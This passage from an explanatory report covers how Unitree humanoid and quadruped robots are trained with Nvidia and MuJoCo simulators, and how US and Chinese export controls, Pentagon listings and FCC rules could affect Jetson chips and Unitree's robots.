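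The extra scale helped less than the project's size suggests. In simulation, a version with 1.2 million weights completed 98.0% of movements of unfamiliar kinds, and the largest version completed 99.6%. The largest version failed a fifth as often, which matters for a robot that can break when it falls, but a smaller laboratory could do useful work with the smaller network.

Following a recorded movement is easier than deciding what to do, so Luo and colleagues connected the policy to GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia model that chooses movements based on camera images and a written instruction. They trained GR00T on demonstrations that people recorded by controlling the robot with virtual-reality equipment.

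| Task for the G1 | Demonstrations | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | 300 | 18 of 20 |
| Pick up a carrot | 3,900, shared with the scrubber | 15 of 20 |
| Pick up a scrubber | 3,900, shared with the carrot | 19 of 20 |
| Open a bin with its foot pedal | 200 | 7 of 10 |
| Put a drink can in the pedal bin | 1,000 | 6 of 10 |
| Put a drill in a box and carry it to a shelf | 300 | 7 of 10 |

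The last three results are rough because there were so few trials. A robot with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80% could plausibly succeed six times out of ten. The robot learned to balance in simulation, using Isaac Lab, but it learned what to do with a can or a drill from human demonstrations.

### GR00T workflows

Nvidia has also tried to produce some demonstrations in simulation. Its Isaac Lab Mimic tool cuts a recorded demonstration into parts, such as reaching for a box and lifting it, then shifts each part to fit a new box position and rejoins them. One human recording can produce many simulated ones. These are most useful for variations in position, since the tool reuses the person's movements and doesn't generate new ways to grip the box.

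The GR00T workflow that Nvidia promised in June for the G1 is now available as an online course. In Nvidia's outline, the user controls a simulated G1, exports the recordings, trains GR00T on them and tests the result in simulation. The second half of the course repeats the process on a physical G1 with a Jetson Thor.

Unitree's own repository for this work, unitree_sim_isaaclab, simulates the G1 and H1-2 with various hands and grippers. The simulated robots use the same network messages as the physical ones, so the same program can control either. Unitree therefore warns users to take care if a real robot is on the same network. The company tested the software on only three graphics cards, all from Nvidia.

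### Training without Isaac

Unitree's public repositories give its customers a choice of simulator, but less choice of chip:

| Unitree repository | Simulator | Robots | Nvidia chip needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unitree_rl_gym | Isaac Gym | Go2, H1, G1 | Yes |
| unitree_rl_lab | Isaac Sim, through Isaac Lab | Go2, H1, G1 | Yes |
| unitree_sim_isaaclab | Isaac Sim, through Isaac Lab | G1, H1-2 | Yes |
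| unitree_rl_mjlab | MuJoCo Warp | Go2, A2, As2, G1, R1, H1-2, H2 | Yes, for training |
| unitree_mujoco | Ordinary MuJoCo | Several | No |

MuJoCo Warp is a version of MuJoCo that runs on GPUs and is built on Nvidia's Warp software. Unitree uses it through mjlab, an open-source framework that organises training tasks much as Isaac Lab does, so an engineer can move a walking task between the two frameworks without redesigning it, although the rewards may need retuning. According to its package page, mjlab requires an Nvidia GPU for training and supports Apple computers only for running trained policies.

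Training doesn't require a large chip. In *Go2 Mjlab Princeton*, a modified copy of Unitree's repository, the developers trained a simulated Go2 to cross obstacles using vision. Training took four hours with 256 copies of the simulated robot running on an RTX 4070, a gaming card with 12 GB of memory.

Ordinary MuJoCo runs on a standard processor from any maker, and Unitree's installation instructions for unitree_mujoco include no Nvidia package. A standard processor is enough to test a control program on one simulated robot. It can also train a walking policy, but a job that takes hours on a graphics chip may take days. Gathering 400 years of experience on standard processors would require a very large cluster.

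Some faster simulators don't need Nvidia chips. MJX, another version of MuJoCo from Google DeepMind, can run on Google's AI chips and some AMD graphics chips. Genesis also supports AMD and Apple chips. Both can simulate a G1, so a laboratory could train one without buying from Nvidia, but it would have to adapt Unitree's training code itself and would find fewer published examples to copy.

Robots already in use would keep working whichever simulator their owners chose next, because an exported policy runs without one.

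### What the licences allow

Isaac Lab's main code has a BSD licence, which lets companies use, change and sell it if they keep the copyright notice. Unitree's older training code, *unitree_rl_gym*, has the same type of licence, according to Ecosyste.ms. Neither licence requires a company to publish the policies it trains.

Nvidia has put Isaac Sim's source code on GitHub under the Apache licence, which also permits commercial use and is explicitly irrevocable. But Isaac Sim depends on other Nvidia components that have proprietary licences, including the Omniverse Kit software it is built on. A company can keep and modify the open code, but it can't rebuild the whole simulator from it alone. Isaac Gym was never open source, so its users can't repair it themselves now that Nvidia has stopped supporting it.

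MuJoCo is simpler, with an Apache licence and no dependence on a proprietary simulator. A company worried about losing access to software therefore has a good reason to keep a MuJoCo version of its training tasks, even if it normally uses Isaac. The licence doesn't help the company obtain chips, which US export rules restrict separately.

### What Unitree uses for its own robots

The repositories are weak evidence of how Unitree trains the walking programs it installs at the factory. Unitree makes them for customers, who may want Isaac because other laboratories use it. The trained policies supplied with unitree_sim_isaaclab are only for testing in simulation, so they are not the programs in the robots Unitree sells.

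The clearest evidence that Unitree has used Nvidia's simulation platform is its March 2024 statement that it trained the H1 there. The statement doesn't identify the simulator used to train later robots, and Unitree had a reason to mention Nvidia that week because Huang had just shown the H1 in his keynote.

Unitree's MuJoCo training code supports the R1 and H2, two of its newer humanoids, but unitree_rl_lab doesn't. Unitree's engineers may have come to prefer MuJoCo, or they may find the smaller framework easier to maintain for customers. The published training code for the newer robots still runs on Nvidia chips, and there is no confirmed case of Unitree training a factory-installed policy on another company's chips.

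## Export controls and what they could cut off

Nvidia can currently ship the Jetson Orin NX and the Jetson Thor to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a US export licence, because neither is powerful enough to need one. But Thor is only about 14% below the limit, and US officials are reportedly considering controls on Jetson modules. A US decision of July 2026 on foreign-made robots is a more immediate problem for the reference robot.

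### Which chips need a licence

The US Commerce Department restricts exports by chip, by buyer and by use. The test for chips is entry 3A090 of its control list, which the department simplified in October 2023, according to Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It relies on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

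If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. Exporters must use the dense rate, which excludes the doubling that chipmakers advertise for sparsity.

The rules in force in August 2026, published on eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), require a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its purpose. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more can also need one, depending on its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its logic circuits in square millimetres). If the maker neither designs nor markets the chip for data centres, only the 4,800 limit applies.

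Nvidia's ratings give these results:

| Nvidia product | Dense rate (trillion operations per second) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| RTX 4070 gaming card | 233 | 8 | about 1,860 |
| Jetson Thor | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 661 | 8 | about 5,290 |
| H200 data-centre chip | 1,979 | 8 | about 15,800 |

Thor's dense rate is half its advertised 2,070 trillion FP4 operations per second. Its 8-bit rate gives the same TPP, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Multiplying the advertised figure by four gives 8,280, which would wrongly suggest that Thor needs a licence.

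Thor is exempt from control because Nvidia sells it for robots rather than data centres. A data-centre chip with the same TPP would be exempt only if its logic circuits covered more than about 2,590 square millimetres, roughly three times the area of the largest single chip that standard factory equipment can print.

A successor only 16% faster would reach the 4,800 limit. Nvidia might still sell it in China through a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which is open to chips above the limit that are not for data centres. The exporter has to notify the Commerce Department before shipping, so the government could object.

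Restrictions on specific buyers can cover much weaker chips. A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List generally can't receive American technology, including an Orin NX, without a licence. An exporter may also need a licence if it knows that a Chinese customer will use a chip for military purposes. Unitree has no confirmed Entity List entry, but the government could add the company without changing any performance threshold.

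### The reported plan for Jetson

US officials were considering tighter export rules for Jetson, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (30 November 2026). They had not decided which models to cover, if any, but the Nano and Orin were candidates. The article names no official, document or other news outlet, and no stronger source has confirmed it, so it is a reason to watch for a proposal but doesn't show that one exists.

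Congress could restrict Jetson exports through legislation. White House officials gave congressional staff feedback in late October on export controls for a package of annual legislation, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. The article is about advanced AI chips, and nothing confirms that the package covers Jetson.

Lowering the TPP limit enough to cover the Orin NX would be awkward for officials, because the new limit would also cover many gaming cards and come close to covering ordinary laptops. A laptop processor that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 320, compared with 400 for the Orin NX. A rule specifically for robot computers, or for sales to certain robot makers, would be easier to write.

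Export controls could single out Thor more easily than the older Orin NX because Thor uses Nvidia's Blackwell chip design. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported that President Trump has said China should not get the newest Blackwell chips. He was presumably talking about data-centre chips, but a ban that named the Blackwell design would cover Thor and not the Orin NX.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone asked about Jetson or Unitree. EconoTimes reported before the hearing that the committee's notice did not list the Jetson proposal as an agenda item. Senators focused on whether Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips had reached China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged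 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules.

Nvidia could also cut supplies without a new rule. Three days before the hearing, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its own restrictions on foreign chip sales. It is unclear whether these restrictions affect Jetson.

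### Renting chips abroad

A US rule of November 2026 affects the training of robots more than the robots themselves. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips had been using them remotely in other countries, and the rule closes that loophole, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule as a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

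The rule doesn't affect a Jetson inside a robot, a graphics card that a Chinese laboratory already owns, or most training of walking policies. The RTX 4070 that trained a simulated Go2 in four hours is well below the limit for gaming cards, so a Chinese laboratory can still buy one.

Larger projects are more exposed. Nvidia's *SONIC* project used 128 graphics chips for a week, or about 21,500 chip-hours. Training a leading language model takes far more, and it is unclear whether a data centre that rented out as much as *SONIC* used would be supplying "significant" computing power. Some data centres may turn Chinese robot companies away to be safe. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

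Chinese companies may still be able to train large models at home. Sputnik reports that Trump earlier approved sales of the H200 to China, although its total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the limit. The government can approve exports that require a licence.

### US restrictions on Unitree's robots

The Pentagon added Unitree to its 1260H list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, a week after Huang presented the reference robot. It had published a similar list in February and withdrawn it without explanation. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the two versions differ mainly in how they treat two memory-chip makers. Unitree was therefore probably on the February list too.

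The listing restricts what the Pentagon buys. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew procurement contracts with Unitree. From 30 June 2027 it also can't buy Unitree's products through another seller, except for products that merely contain a listed company's components. The listing doesn't prevent Nvidia from selling chips to Unitree or a university from buying a robot with its own money. It may still deter universities with military funding, and American universities, police departments and the military have all regularly bought Unitree robots, according to The Wire China (2026).

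On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put foreign-made advanced robots on its Covered List. The FCC must authorise most devices with a radio before companies can sell them in the United States, and new models of these robots can no longer get that authorisation without an exemption. A robot counts as advanced if it can move autonomously, sense its surroundings, run AI on board and connect to a network, according to a commentary on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026). The rules consider where the robot is made and whether American components account for at least 65% of component costs, a threshold that rises to 70% in 2029.

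Unitree's existing models are safe from the FCC's restrictions for now. The company said in a prospectus update that the G1, H2, R1, Go2, B2 and A2 already had FCC authorisation, according to 钛媒体's *宇树科技：FCC相关禁令不会影响公司现有主要产品*. The FCC can still revoke that authorisation, 凤凰网 noted in a summary of Reuters' reporting. The United States supplied 13.3% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, down from 19.5% in 2024, according to 虎嗅网's *从FCC限制到白宫公告* (2026). The 2025 share was roughly 225 million yuan ($33 million).

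The H2 Plus is not among the models Unitree named. If the FCC accepts it as a version of the H2, Stanford, Ai2 and the San Diego laboratory can buy it as planned, but if it counts as a new model, Unitree needs an exemption first. It could count as new because its computer and hands differ from the H2's. Neither an authorisation nor an exemption has been confirmed. The robot would have difficulty meeting the 65% test because its body is Chinese and its hands come from a Singapore company. ETH Zurich can buy one either way, because the FCC has no authority over sales in Switzerland.

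In one encouraging precedent, an American company called Lightberry received conditional approval for a robot based on Unitree's G1 after it promised to replace the sensors, computer and software, 虎嗅网 reports. The reference robot already has an Nvidia computer and Nvidia software, but Unitree's own control program and cameras might still worry regulators. The FCC is concerned that connected robots could collect data for surveillance or be controlled remotely.

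More restrictions may follow. On 28 October, the White House declared that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threatened national security. It ordered negotiations with trading partners and kept tariffs and quotas as options.

### China's export licences

From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots. The Commerce Ministry's notice (2026) covers a robot that weighs at least 80 kilograms with its battery or 65 without it. It also covers a lighter robot that can, for example, run at 20 kilometres an hour, travel 15 kilometres or climb 30 centimetres. It sets higher thresholds for the speed, range, jumping and climbing of wheeled-leg robots.

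The reference robot, which Nvidia says weighs about 68 kilograms, is close to the weight limits. If that figure includes the battery, which probably weighs 5 or 6 kilograms, the robot weighs about 62 or 63 without it. But under the notice, the weight with battery is measured "at rated load", and 7 kilograms in each hand would bring the total to about 82.

This ambiguity doesn't matter much, because the notice exempts one- and two-legged robots unless they can join together into a controlled machine. Unitree can therefore export its humanoids without a hardware licence, however heavy they are. Exporters must list the specifications of uncontrolled robots that come close to the limits, and customs can hold a shipment if it doubts those specifications. This could delay the reference robot. Unitree's large B2 quadruped is more likely to need a licence, because its advertised top speed is above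 6 metres a second (21.6 kilometres an hour).

The software rules could matter more to Nvidia. They cover operating systems, simulation tools and model-training systems designed specially for any legged robot, including humanoids. A similar rule covers know-how for hands, sensors, navigation and motion control, exempting only motion control used in basic research. Unitree may therefore need a licence to give Nvidia technical help with the H2 Plus. The notice leaves unclear whether the rules apply to code that is already public, such as Unitree's training repositories, or to the programs installed on an exempt robot.

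Joints need a licence only if they are specially designed for a controlled robot and exceed limits on both torque and torque per kilogram. Humanoid joints should therefore be exempt.

Unitree's shares fell as much as 9.2% the next day, according to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026). The company said it was still assessing the effect, 凤凰网 reported. Investors had reason to be nervous because 732 million yuan of Unitree's 2025 revenue came from abroad, but the exemption for humanoids protects an important part of that business.

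### No new Jetson shipments

If the United States stopped Jetson exports to China, Unitree would run short of computers for the EDU versions of the G1, Go2 and R1, and for the H2 Plus. Basic models would be unaffected. How soon the shortage began would depend on how many modules Unitree and its distributors had in stock, which is unknown. Robots already in laboratories would keep working, but broken modules would be harder to replace in China.

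Chinese laboratories would suffer most. A university in California could buy a robot without a Jetson and fit one itself, because buying the Jetson would involve no export to China. Unitree could also send H2 Plus bodies to a partner abroad to have the Thor installed. Its customers in China would have to find old stock, rely on smuggled modules or move their programs to another chip.

### A ban on dealings with Unitree

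An Entity List entry would do more damage than a Jetson ban, because it would also cover other American parts. Even the basic G1 uses an Intel camera. Unitree would have to replace any part it couldn't get a licence for, and production would be at risk once its stocks ran out.

The reference robot would be at risk immediately, because Nvidia would need licences to send Thor modules and unpublished technical information to Unitree. Nvidia might prefer to direct laboratories to the Agile ONE SN. Unitree could still download Isaac Lab, since US export rules generally don't cover published open-source code.

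American laboratories could still buy from Unitree, because the Entity List restricts exports to a company, not purchases from it. Full financial sanctions would stop both. Existing customers would then lose official repairs and spare parts, and Unitree would lose its American revenue. No such sanctions on Unitree are confirmed.

### Loss of training chips

Cutting off data-centre chips would have the slowest effect. Unitree's existing robots would keep working, and customers in other countries would keep their own chips. Unitree could still train walking policies on gaming cards.

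The cut would hurt Unitree's efforts to train large models that decide what a robot does, because these need far more computing. A shortage might make its robots less capable a year or more later, but it would be hard to tell whether the shortage was the cause. Imported chips already in China would reduce the effect. Chinese chips would also help, though Unitree would have to adapt its training code to use them.

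### Arguments about controls

Supporters of controls point to military use. A camera-equipped robot that can find its own way through a building is useful to an army. China's government has strengthened this argument by justifying its own export licences on the grounds that the robots could help with reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

However, a Jetson ban would be an imprecise way to prevent this. A Unitree robot can walk without a Jetson, and a soldier can steer it by remote control. The ban would mainly affect autonomy, such as recognising people or navigating without a radio link. Autonomy has the most military potential, but the Orin NX has substitutes with similar ratings. The military case for a ban is therefore stronger for Thor, which is harder to replace.

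Controls could also give Washington leverage, since it could offer to restore supplies in return for a concession. The threat of controls is strongest while Unitree's customers depend on Nvidia software, but it also gives them a reason to stop using that software. China can also retaliate. An industry source told 第一财经 (*美国对机器人进口“筑墙”*, 2026) that American robot makers get some of their parts from China and that these exports were not yet affected.

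Huang argues that chip bans won't hold back China's technology industry in the long run and will make American products less competitive, according to Sputnik. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits Jetson rather well. Researchers who write for Nvidia's software tend to keep buying Nvidia's computers, and a ban would push Chinese laboratories to build up the same body of code for a domestic chip. The counterargument is that China wants its own chips anyway, so continued sales may only help its robot makers in the meantime. Both sides are guessing about how much a ban would speed up the switch.

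The 虎嗅网 commentary predicts that if universities can't buy new models, Chinese robots will no longer be used in leading research and China will lose influence over the field's data and tests. American laboratories would have fewer robots to choose from and couldn't easily repeat experiments done elsewhere on the latest Unitree models.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, says the FCC's decision will protect American security and support domestic robot makers. Those makers may need years to fill the gap. 虎嗅网 reports that Matic, which assembles robots in California, did not reach the 65% share even for the parts it bought from American suppliers. Parts such as motors, sensors and power supplies were expensive or hard to find in the United States. For the next few years, the FCC's exemptions will probably matter more to American laboratories than the domestic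 industry its decision is meant to encourage.
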